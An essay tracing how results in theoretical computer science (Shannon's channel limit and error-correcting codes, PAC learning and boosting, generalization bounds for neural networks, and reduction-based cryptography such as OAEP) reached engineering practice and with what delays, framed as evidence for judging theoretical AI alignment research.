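# How often and how slowly theoretical computer science has become useful, and what that implies for funding alignment theory

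## What counts as theory reaching practice

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of computation: what computers can compute, learn, hide or verify, and how efficiently. It produces definitions and theorems rather than machines or programs. SIGACT, the international association of the field's researchers, calls it "the formal analysis of efficient computation and computational processes" and counts cryptography, information theory, machine learning and program verification within it. Some definitions are narrower. In *What Is Theoretical Computer Science?*, Vardi complains that the American branch of the field narrowed in the 1980s, when subjects such as program verification moved to their own conferences. The wide definition is more useful for judging practical effect, because a theorem about programs can reach engineers whichever conference published it.

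Some researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, want theorems before very capable systems arrive. They fear, as Aaronson does in *Theory and AI Alignment*, that purely empirical ideas "will stop working when it counts". Their main evidence that such theorems could be useful is what earlier theorems did. *How theory can help AI safety*, a statement by researchers in the mathematical theory of agents, cites Alan Turing on universal computers and Claude Shannon on communication. How often theory has become useful, and how long it took, depends a good deal on what one counts as theory reaching practice.

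### Growth, reductions and worst cases

Many results in the field concern how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size n of the input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. When n is 60, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take less than four millionths of a second to perform n² steps and about 36 years to perform 2ⁿ.

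Faster hardware barely helps a method whose running time grows exponentially. In the same time, a machine a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times longer with an n² method, but only about twenty units longer with a 2ⁿ method. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), a history of error-correcting codes, estimates that computing technology had improved by roughly a factor of a million since 1971, and credits that gain with letting designers build any polynomial method they could think of. Theorists therefore treat "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and still infeasible.

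A reduction is a procedure that turns any solution of one problem into a solution of another. For example, finding the median of a list of numbers reduces to sorting, because the median is the middle entry of the sorted list. Sorting is therefore at least as hard as finding the median. Programmers use reductions every day to solve a new problem with an old tool. Theorists often use them to show that a new problem is hard. If an old problem that everyone believes to be hard has a fast reduction to the new one, then a fast method for the new problem would give a fast method for the old one. The new problem must therefore be hard too, provided that the belief about the old one is correct. A theorem that holds only if some unproved assumption is true is called a conditional result, and much of the theory that engineers rely on has this form.

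Worst-case analysis judges a method by how long it takes on the hardest possible input of each size, even if the method is fast on almost every other input. The resulting guarantee covers every input, including one chosen by an adversary. But this measure can mislead. Vardi's example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved a theorem that marked the problem as computationally hard, yet over the past thirty years programs that solve it have become industrial tools. Vardi writes that the theory "does not explain or predict" their effectiveness.

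### Four routes from theorem to engineering

Theory reaches engineers in at least four ways.

- An algorithm that people run. Andrew Viterbi published a decoding procedure in 1967 as a device for proving bounds on error rates, and during the 1970s it became part of NASA's standard for deep-space communication.
- A proof that something is possible. Turing showed that a single machine, given different inputs, can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, so nobody has to build a new machine for each task.
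- A proof that something is impossible or costly. Shannon showed that no code can carry data reliably above a certain rate, so designers who come close to that rate know that little improvement remains.
- A definition that changes what engineers aim for. Shannon's measure of information in bits made text, sound and video the same kind of traffic, which one communication line can carry.

Some kinds of useful theory are easier to trace than others. Source code and standards documents often name an algorithm's inventor. An impossibility proof is useful because it stops people from attempting something that can't be done, and nobody keeps a record of projects that never began, so any tally of useful theory probably undercounts such proofs.

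It may also miss the harm they do. According to *How theory can help AI safety*, people who learn that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm generally give up on solving it exactly and settle for approximations. The people who built satisfiability solvers sought exact answers anyway, and an engineer who had read the worst-case result as a forecast of performance in practice would have missed a valuable technology.

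### Dating a passage into practice

The theory date of a case is the year someone first published the result that later mattered. First use is the year a working system outside research first depended on that result. Wide use starts in the year the result became part of a common standard, product or tool. The lag is the number of years from the theory date to wide use, unless it is labeled as a lag to first use.

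Even with fixed terms the answer moves with the choice of events, and Shannon's theory of communication shows by how much. In 1948 Shannon proved that a channel of bandwidth W, with a given ratio of signal power to noise power (SNR), can carry data reliably at any rate R that satisfies

R < W log₂(1 + SNR)

and at no rate above that limit. A channel one megahertz wide, with a signal fifteen times as strong as the noise, can carry up to four million bits a second. The proof picks a long code at random and shows that it will very probably work, which is a long way from a usable design. A receiver that compares the incoming signal with every possible message of k bits must make 2ᵏ comparisons, and at k = 60 that is the 36-year computation again.

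The search for codes that a receiver could decode in practice took decades. According to Costello and Forney, the first code used in space flew on a Pioneer probe in 1968. Reed–Solomon codes, an algebraic family from 1960, flew on Voyager in 1977 and entered the compact disc standard in 1980. Turbo codes, which appeared in 1993, needed only about 17 percent more signal power than Shannon's minimum. According to *Erdal Arıkan*, a profile from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, Arıkan's 2009 paper on polar codes gave a constructive and practical way to reach Shannon's limit, and the designers of the 5G mobile standard chose the codes in 2017. TU Berlin's *Polar Codes* dates the adoption to 2018, the year the standard was released.

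| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's theorem, 1948 | First code in space, 1968 | 20 |
| Shannon's theorem, 1948 | Compact disc, 1980 | 32 |
| Shannon's theorem, 1948 | Turbo codes come close to the limit, 1993 | 45 |
| Shannon's theorem, 1948 | Polar codes in the 5G standard, 2018 | 70 |
| Reed–Solomon codes, 1960 | Compact disc, 1980 | 20 |
| Polar codes, 2009 | 5G standard, 2018 | 9 |

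For the polar codes in 5G phones, an advocate of theory can quote a lag of nine years, counting from the 2009 result, and a sceptic can quote seventy, counting from Shannon's founding paper. It is more sensible to count from the particular result a system depends on than from the founding paper of its field. By that rule, the compact disc counts from 1960 and the polar codes from 2009. Shannon's theorem is harder to date. It showed that reliable transmission is possible close to the limit, but no common standard achieved this until after 1993. Costello and Forney, who worked in the field for much of that time, write that it took "only 50 years", and since turbo codes were in the standards for third-generation mobile phones by 2006, the lag was between 45 and 58 years.

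The date of first use is also uncertain. The Pioneer probe is a convenient milestone, but a company called Codex, which opened in 1962, sold hundreds of decoders during the 1960s. Counting those could make the date up to six years earlier.

Some of the delay was also due to the chip industry rather than to theory. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, a speaker announced that coding research was dead. Irwin Jacobs, who later led one of the main coding companies of the decade, held out an integrated circuit and said that this was the future of coding. He was right in that many of the better methods could not be used until there was hardware that could run them.

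### Attribution and the counterfactual test

Even if a theorem came before a product, the product may not have needed it. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay on how to judge theoretical research, illustrates the difficulty by asking which parts of a cellphone would not exist without the theory of relativity, and how biology would differ today if Darwin's theory had come fifty years later.

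The field's own accounts tend to pass over this. In *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020*, Chawla, Nelson and colleagues (2021) credit theory with the principles behind Google's PageRank, with the polar codes in 5G, and with consistent hashing, a way of spreading data over many servers so that adding or removing one server moves little of the data. They write that consistent hashing "in large part spawned" the internet company Akamai. They wrote the report to win support for the field, and a list of successes cannot show how often theory succeeds. Each example also still needs to be checked separately.

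Polar codes pass that check only in part. Arıkan's theorem concerns what happens as blocks of data grow without limit. At practical lengths, TU Berlin notes, polar codes with the simple decoder perform several decibels worse than the rival low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes (three decibels is a factor of two in power). Practical systems therefore use a stronger decoder, which keeps a list of candidate messages and uses a checksum to choose among them. The downlink control messages that polar codes protect in 5G are 12 to 140 bits long. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (2018) describes a struggle to meet the standard's demands for flexible rates and quick decoding. The construction came from theory, but the property that made it famous seems to matter little at such short lengths.

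For each case, we therefore have to ask whether engineers would have reached the same result without the theorem, and how much later. The best evidence is independent rediscovery, because it shows roughly when the idea would have appeared without the original work. Robert Gallager published LDPC codes in 1963, but they were far too complex for the machines of the time, and coding researchers largely forgot them for more than thirty years. In the mid-1990s, David MacKay and Daniel Spielman, working separately, arrived at similar codes. LDPC codes now protect user data in 5G, according to Lee's overview of 5G channel coding.

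The dating rules give LDPC codes a lag of several decades. The codes would probably have arrived at about the same time even if Gallager had never published. This inference is uncertain, since Michael Tanner had extended Gallager's work in 1981 and ideas can spread without being cited. Still, it suggests that a long lag may be very weak evidence about what the early publication caused.

Turbo codes came from both tinkering and theory. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, was studying how to implement an existing decoder on a chip. He read a remark that such a decoder acts as a kind of amplifier, and wondered what would happen if its output were fed back in. When Berrou and two colleagues presented the result in 1993, many coding researchers assumed the measurements were wrong. The invention relied on earlier theoretical work. The component codes went back to a 1955 paper and the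 decoding algorithm to a 1974 one. Gérard Battail, whose work inspired the inventors, had long argued for codes that resemble random ones, an idea that descends from Shannon's proof. Engineers without any of this theory might eventually have built something similar, but without Shannon's limit they could not have known that almost no further gain was available.

The test gives a mixed result for Shannon's theorem. Without the theorem, engineers would probably have had useful error-correcting codes at about the same time. Richard Hamming, a colleague at Bell Labs, had already devised a working code, which Shannon's 1948 paper mentions. For the next two decades most of the field pursued algebraic codes with a different goal, making valid messages differ in as many positions as possible. This work produced the compact disc's codes but never reached the theorem's limit. Codes close to the limit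 would very likely have come later without the theorem, because it supplied both the target and the hint that long, random-looking codes could hit it. The history gives no good basis for saying how many years later.

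## PAC learning and boosting

Learning theory studies when a program can learn a rule from examples, and how many examples and how much computing time it needs. Its central framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, began as a definition, and a question about that definition led to boosting, a method later used to find faces in photographs and predict clicks on advertisements. The framework's guarantees are almost useless for large neural networks.

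### A definition of learning

Turing and his contemporaries made calculation a subject for mathematics by choosing a precise model of it. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set out to do the same for learning. A National Science Foundation grant partly funded the work.

In the modern form of the model, examples arrive at random from a distribution D that the learner doesn't know. A hidden rule c, which belongs to a known class of rules H, labels each example yes or no. The learner sees some labeled examples and must produce a rule h of its own. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh example from D. An algorithm PAC-learns the class H if, for every c in H, every D, and every pair of small numbers ε and δ, it meets two conditions:

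- With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of h is at most ε.
- The running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

"Approximately correct" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky draw of examples. Valiant's original version differed in detail, using one parameter for both purposes, letting the learner query an oracle, and requiring that the learned rule produce no false positives.

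The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it is a form of worst-case analysis. But it applies only when new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### How many examples are enough

For a finite class H, a short argument gives a sufficient number of examples. Suppose the learner always outputs a rule that agrees with all m of its examples. Take one bad rule, with error above ε. It agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

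m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

One example is the class of conjunctions over 20 yes-or-no variables, such as "x₁ and not x₄ and x₉". Each variable can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 20 × (21.97 + 4.61), which rounds up to 532 examples. That is about one example for every two thousand of the more than one million possible inputs.

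The learner also has to find a conjunction that fits, which is easy here. It can start with all 40 variables and negated variables and remove each one that some positive example contradicts.

The same formula gives a useless bound when the class is too large. If H contains every possible yes-or-no function of 20 variables, ln|H| is about 727,000 and the bound is about 14.5 million examples, almost fourteen times as many as it would take to see every possible input once. Learning from a sample is possible only if the learner can exclude most rules in advance or has some reason to prefer a few of them.

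Many useful classes are infinite, such as the straight lines that divide points in the plane. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|H| with a measure that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in Moscow around 1970. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points yes or no, some rule in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Lines in the plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected this measure to Valiant's model in 1986. If the VC dimension is finite, a number of examples roughly proportional to it is enough.

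The statistical half of PAC learning existed more than a decade before Valiant. He added the requirement that learning take only polynomial time, which introduced a new kind of limit. Valiant noted that a good encryption function is easy to compute, yet attackers can't work out how to imitate it even after seeing its output on many inputs of their choice. If such functions exist, some rules that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn, however many examples are available.

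### From a weak learner to an accurate one

The definition of PAC learning requires an algorithm to reach any accuracy the user chooses. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether a much weaker guarantee is enough. If an efficient algorithm is guaranteed only an error of at most ½ − γ, slightly better than a coin toss, for every distribution, can some efficient algorithm learn the same class to any accuracy?

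Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that weak learnability implies strong learnability. The proof calls the weak learner three times. The first call uses the original distribution. The second uses a distribution on which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so the second rule must add new information. The third uses only examples on which the first two rules disagree. A majority vote of the three rules has a lower error than any of them. For example, if each has an error of 40 percent on its own distribution, the vote has an error of at most 35.2 percent. Applying the construction repeatedly to its own output makes the error as low as desired.

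This settled the question in principle but was clumsy to run. Freund's *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (1990) gave a method that combines the smallest possible number of rules in a single vote. However, the user had to know γ in advance, and in practice nobody does.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) removed the flaw. Freund and Schapire were studying how a gambler should divide bets among friends whose luck varies, and they adapted their solution to boosting. The result, AdaBoost, works as follows.

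1. Give each of the N training examples the weight 1/N.
2. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and train the weak learner on the weighted examples. Call its rule hₜ.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. Call this total eₜ.
4. Compute βₜ = eₜ/(1 − eₜ), which is below 1 if hₜ beats chance. Multiply the weight of every example that hₜ got right by βₜ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. Then classify new examples by a vote in which hₜ has ln(1/βₜ) votes.

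If the first rule has an error of 0.4, then β is 2/3, and the total weight of the examples it got right falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as that of the examples it got wrong. On the new weights the old rule is no better than a coin toss, so the weak learner has to find a different rule. The first rule gets 0.41 votes in the final vote, while a rule with an error of 0.1 would get 2.2.

A bound on the training error follows from keeping track of the total weight. Each round multiplies it by 2eₜ. An example that the final vote gets wrong must have kept a good deal of its weight, at least 1/N times the product of all the √βₜ. The total leaves room for only so many examples like that, and dividing one quantity by the other shows that the share of training examples the vote gets wrong is at most the product of the terms 2√(eₜ(1 − eₜ)). If every rule beats chance by at least γ, this is at most

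exp(−2γ²T)

If each rule is right 60 percent of the time (γ = 0.1), 231 rounds of boosting guarantee a training error of at most 1 percent. If each is right 55 percent of the time (γ = 0.05), the same guarantee takes 922 rounds. It holds only if the weak learner keeps its edge over chance as the weights shift toward the hardest examples. Freund and Schapire expected this to become harder in later rounds, and they designed the bound to improve when some rules are more accurate, instead of depending only on the worst one.

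Experiments and theory were already influencing each other. In 1993 Harris Drucker, Schapire and Patrice Simard used an earlier form of boosting on neural networks and found that adding up the networks' outputs worked better than taking a simple vote, though they had no theoretical reason for adding them. AdaBoost's final step, which was derived mathematically, adds up outputs in the same way.

Low training error would not help much if the rule failed on new data. Boosting usually doesn't fit noise, although the VC bound suggests that it eventually should. The bound gets worse with every round because a vote among more rules belongs to a richer class. *Boosting the margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1997) described it as surprising that test error commonly does not rise even when the combined rule becomes very large. The paper argued that further rounds make the vote more decisive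 on the training examples, and that this decisiveness, called the margin, matters more than the number of voters. Two years after the field's best practical algorithm was invented, the standard bound had already failed to describe how it behaved.

### Boosting in use

Paul Viola and Michael Jones built the best-known early application, a face detector, in 2001. Each of their weak rules only compared the brightness of neighboring rectangles in a small window of the image and applied a threshold. AdaBoost selected the few most useful comparisons from over 180,000 candidates. The detector ran a couple of quick comparisons first and immediately discarded most windows, so it ran the remaining comparisons only on promising ones. It processed about 15 frames a second on an ordinary 700 MHz processor.

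Gradient boosting, a descendant of AdaBoost, became the standard tool for data in tables, such as sales records or insurance claims. The statistician Jerome Friedman published the method in 2001. Each new rule is a small decision tree that the program fits to the errors left by the previous trees. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) described a fast implementation and reported its use in competitions. Of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks. Every top-ten team in that year's KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, also used XGBoost. By then, companies were also using boosted trees to predict clicks on advertisements.

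Chen and Guestrin attribute XGBoost's success mainly to its ability to handle very large data, and report that it ran over ten times faster than existing programs on one machine. Much of that performance came from engineering, such as arranging data to suit the processor's cache. Some came from a different kind of theory. The program chooses where to split a tree using a compressed summary of each column, which avoids sorting all the data, and Chen and Guestrin proved how much accuracy the summary loses.

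Boosted trees have since lost their lead on the standard benchmarks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first with ordinary tuning, but combining several tuned versions of each method put neural networks ahead on average. Tabular foundation models did best on small datasets. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, which then use a new table's labeled rows to predict its missing labels without further training.

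The foundation models improved quickly. On the same 51 datasets, *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained only on artificial tables beat automated systems that spend hours searching for the best combination of methods. No boosted-tree program is in the top twelve on either of the paper's two leaderboards, although the automated systems listed there include boosted trees among the methods they combine.

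The gap is narrower on harder data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) tested 11 methods on 142 datasets, including some where the test cases come from a later period than the training data, or from a group, such as a hospital or country, that is absent from it. Foundation models were clearly best on half of the datasets and level with the best conventional method on another fifth. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tables with unfamiliar groups. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported a model that ranks first on that benchmark overall, but tuned conventional neural networks still lead on its large, grouped and time-ordered tables.

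Leaderboards are an imperfect guide to how widely a method is used. Erickson and colleagues think that many practitioners prefer boosted trees because the software is better maintained. That advantage could last years longer than the trees' lead in accuracy.

### Whether engineers needed the theory

The theory of boosting dates from 1989, when Schapire presented the conference version of the proof. The Kaggle figures show wide use by 2015, a lag of at most 26 years. XGBoost depends on a later result, Friedman's gradient boosting, and the lag from that result is at most 14 years. Both figures are upper limits because TreeNet, a commercial gradient boosting program, was on sale before XGBoost existed.

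Statisticians might have developed boosting without PAC learning. Since at least the 1970s they had been fitting models in stages, with each stage correcting the errors of the last, and Leo Breiman had developed decision trees and a method of averaging many of them. In 2000 Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that AdaBoost fits a familiar statistical model in stages, using an unusual measure of error. Gradient boosting generalizes that observation, and its derivation doesn't require weak learners or the PAC definition.

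However, this was a reinterpretation, whereas LDPC codes were independently rediscovered. The statisticians had the components for two decades but combined them only after AdaBoost had shown how well the combination worked. The question that led to AdaBoost also makes little sense outside Valiant's framework, because there is little reason to ask for "slightly better than chance on every distribution" unless one has already defined learning as success on every distribution. Statisticians would probably have developed boosted trees eventually, and the theory probably brought them forward by some years, though any specific number would be a guess.

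Support vector machines, the other famous product of learning theory, have a different origin. When a line can separate two kinds of points, many lines can, and a support vector machine finds the one with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. A function called a kernel lets it do the same in a space with far more dimensions without computing the points' coordinates there, which amounts to drawing curved boundaries in the original space. VC theory helps explain why this can work, because a wide gap limits the richness of the class of possible boundaries even when the number of dimensions is enormous.

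The encyclopedia article *Computational learning theory* gives the usual account, in which PAC theory inspired boosting and VC theory led to support vector machines. The second claim needs some qualification, because Vapnik was already working on separators with the widest gap in the early 1960s, before the theorems on VC dimension appeared. In 1992, Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik combined these separators with kernels at Bell Labs, and a version that tolerates mislabeled points followed in 1995. Free software had made the method a common tool by the early 2000s, about 30 years after the VC theorems and about 10 years after the 1992 paper.

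Vapnik developed both the theory and the method, which makes their effects hard to separate. The theory gave him a reason to keep working on wide gaps for three decades and gave other researchers a reason to trust the method in high dimensions. Users mostly ignored the bounds and chose their settings by testing on held-out data. Valiant's contribution, the concern with polynomial time, played almost no part in this line of work.

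### Large neural networks

The bound for finite classes also applies to neural networks. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of at most 2 to the power 52.8 million possible networks. With ε = 0.05, the formula requires over 700 million training examples, but networks of that size learn to classify images well from 50,000. With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below about 730, and no error rate can exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, and bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous here too.

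In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested whether this accounting was merely loose because the networks people train in practice come from some much smaller class. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On new images they were right about 10 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance, while the same kind of network trained on the true labels was right more than 85 percent of the time.

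The experiment rules out explanations that rely on a bound determined only by the class of functions the network can represent. Such a bound has the same value for true labels and random ones. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points, so the bound has to allow for a gap that large and can't explain why the gap is small with true labels. The networks still did well on true labels without the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

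A successful bound therefore has to depend on the network that training actually finds. One approach measures how far that network can be compressed. If someone fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, and the trained network has a description of b bits in it, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This is the finite-class argument again, except that hypotheses with shorter descriptions get tighter bounds. If the network above could be compressed to 5,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 would be 19 percentage points above the training error. A network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed that far, because it has to store about 166,000 bits of labels. With that many bits the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

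PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, rest on a similar idea. They apply to a random choice among networks near the trained one, and the penalty depends on how far this distribution has moved from one fixed in advance. The penalty is smaller for a network in a broad region of good solutions, because its parameters don't need to be specified precisely. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to guarantee an error of at most about 16 percent for a network on a simplified task of reading handwritten digits, where the measured error was about 3 percent. Two years later Wenda Zhou and colleagues combined both ideas for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and proved an error of at most 96.5 percent. That was better than the 99.9 percent expected from guessing, but too loose to be useful in engineering.

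By 2025 researchers had applied the method to language models. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied models whose size grows in proportion to their training text, as is common practice. Their bound on the gap between training and test performance depends on the number of parameters per word fragment of training text, how much the model's loss varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored less precisely. As models grow, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound shrinks too. This trend at least agrees with what developers see, whereas the classical bounds get worse as models grow.

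Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an explanation. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that it largely does, because large networks can represent almost anything but are softly biased toward simple solutions, and compression bounds have covered that situation for decades. The argument is persuasive about why a compressible network should do well on new data. It is weaker on why training finds compressible networks, which an engineer would most like to know before paying for a training run. These bounds mostly certify networks that have already been trained, and by then a few thousand held-out examples give a much tighter estimate of a network's error with almost no extra effort.

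## Cryptography proved secure by reduction

Nobody can test a cipher against attacks that don't exist yet. Since the 1980s cryptographers have therefore tried to prove that breaking a system is at least as hard as some mathematical problem for which nobody has found an efficient solution. These proofs, called reductions, are conditional because nobody has proved that any of the underlying problems is hard.

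### Public keys before the web

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to share a key, for example by courier. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, showed how two strangers can agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Both know a prime p and a number g. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ on division by p, written gᵃ mod p. The other chooses b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 23, g = 5 and the secrets 6 and 15, the messages are 8 and 19 and the shared key is 2. An eavesdropper who could recover the secret 6 from the message 8 could compute the key. That is easy when p is 23, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary computer when p has thousands of bits.

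In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which encrypts messages directly. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, together with an exponent e. The sender turns a message m into mᵉ mod N. With N = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 becomes 31. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that the exponent 7 recovers the message, since 31⁷ mod 33 is 4. For real keys, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the two primes in a practical amount of time.

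Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found most of this earlier. James Ellis argued in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. According to Bruce Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis was following up an older idea in which the receiver does all the work. Clifford Cocks devised essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a method closely related to Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim that GCHQ's discoveries came first.

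Two groups found the same ideas within a few years of each other, so public-key cryptography would probably have appeared at about the same time without Diffie and Hellman. However, the secret version led to no public standard, so the later history depended on someone publishing the ideas.

The published version also came into use slowly. Diffie and Hellman expected computer networks to create a need for their methods, but in 1976 few people had any reason to send secrets to a stranger's computer. Some commercial software used RSA in the 1980s. Wide use came in 1995, 19 years after publication, when the browser company Netscape built public-key encryption into its software so that customers could send credit card numbers to shops. Most of that delay was due to a lack of demand. Encrypted connections now make up 95 percent of web requests on Cloudflare, a network that relays traffic for many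 websites, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

### Defining security as a game

RSA in the form above has an obvious weakness. An eavesdropper who knows that a message is either "yes" or "no" can work out which it is without finding the primes, by encrypting both words with the public key and seeing which result matches the intercepted ciphertext.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed a stricter goal, that someone who sees the encrypted message should learn nothing at all about its contents. This is semantic security. Cryptographers usually state it as an equivalent game between an attacker and a challenger:

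1. The challenger generates a public and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. An attacker's advantage is how far their chance of being right is from ½. A scheme is semantically secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. A scheme that always encrypts a message the same way cannot meet this definition, so encryption has to involve random choices.

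Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that meets it, under an assumption about square numbers. A number is a square modulo n if it is the remainder when some r² is divided by n. For n = 21, the product of the primes 3 and 7, the only squares that share no factor with n are 1, 4 and 16. The numbers 5, 17 and 20 are not squares, but they pass the same quick test as the squares. Someone who knows the primes can tell the two groups apart at once, because the squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and the others leave 2. When n has hundreds of digits and the primes are secret, nobody knows a feasible way to tell them apart.

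The public key is n and one non-square y from the second group. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random r and sends r² mod n for a 0 or y·r² mod n for a 1. With y = 5, a 0 becomes 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 becomes 5, 17 or 20.

### Turning an attacker into a solver

The security proof shows that anyone who wins the game could also recognize squares. Suppose that some program, for a given n, guesses the encrypted bit correctly 60 percent of the time. We want to know whether a number z that passes the quick test is a square. A second program, the solver, can find out by playing the challenger:

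1. Pick a random s, and give the attacker n and z·s² mod n as the public key.
2. Flip a coin to choose a bit, encrypt the bit with that key and hand over the ciphertext.
3. Record whether the attacker guesses the bit.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the attacker was right at least 550 times, answer "not a square". Otherwise, answer "square".

If z is not a square, the key is genuine and the attacker is right about 600 times. If z is a square, the key is fake. Both 0 and 1 then encrypt to a random square, so the ciphertext contains no information about the bit and the attacker is right about 500 times. The solver gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand runs. So if recognizing squares is infeasible, no feasible attacker can be right 60 percent of the time. With more repetitions, the argument also works for smaller advantages.

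The solver runs the attacker without knowing how it works, so the proof, unlike testing, covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme was far too inefficient for general use, because it typically encrypts each bit of the message as about a thousand bits. Their definition of security was much more influential. It gave designers a goal, and later definitions extended it.

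The most important extension also lets the attacker submit ciphertexts of their own and receive the decryptions, before and after seeing the target, as long as they don't submit the target itself. Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon formulated this version in 1991. Seven years later, Daniel Bleichenbacher was the first to show that deployed web servers allowed something close to this. The definition might have seemed excessive until then, since nobody would knowingly decrypt messages for an attacker. But servers returned an error when they received a badly formatted message, and by sending about a million altered ciphertexts and watching for errors, an attacker could decrypt a recorded session. The message format, version 1.5 of the PKCS #1 standard, had no security proof.

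### OAEP and its flawed proof

A replacement was already available. Bellare and Rogaway (1995), in *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption*, a paper they first presented in 1994, described a way to scramble a message before applying RSA. The scheme, OAEP, uses two hash functions, G and H, which turn an input into a scrambled string of fixed length. The sender adds a block of zeros to the message m, picks a random string r, and computes

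s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The sender then applies RSA to s and t joined together. The receiver reverses the steps and rejects the message if the zeros are missing.

Bellare and Rogaway analyzed the scheme in the random oracle model, which treats G and H as perfectly random functions that an attacker can use only by asking for their values. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so the model is an idealization.

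A solver that plays the challenger in the stronger game has to decrypt the attacker's ciphertexts without the private key. Bellare and Rogaway had the solver log every value of G and H that the attacker requests. An attacker who builds a valid ciphertext must have asked for G(r) and H(s), so the solver can recover the message from the log. If no entry matches, the zeros are almost certainly missing and the solver can safely reject the ciphertext.

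Version 2 of the PKCS #1 standard adopted OAEP in 1998, four years after Bellare and Rogaway presented it. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) suggested that OAEP was popular partly because many people believed it had a security proof, and showed that it had none. The argument with the log doesn't account for the target ciphertext, which the challenger made using requests for G and H that aren't on the attacker's log. An attacker might be able to modify the target into a new valid ciphertext that uses the same r, without asking for G(r).

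Shoup gave an example in which this works. He replaced RSA with a function that leaves s readable and encrypts t so that anyone can flip chosen bits of t without the key. The attacker flips some message bits in s, leaves the zeros alone, and corrects t by XORing it with H(s) ⊕ H(s′), where s′ is the altered s. The result is a valid encryption of the original message with those bits flipped. The attacker asks for its decryption and flips the bits back to recover the message.

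Nobody knows whether such a function exists. Shoup proved that one exists in a hypothetical world where every program can consult a certain oracle. A black-box reduction would also be valid in that world, so no black-box reduction can show that OAEP is secure for every function that is hard to invert.

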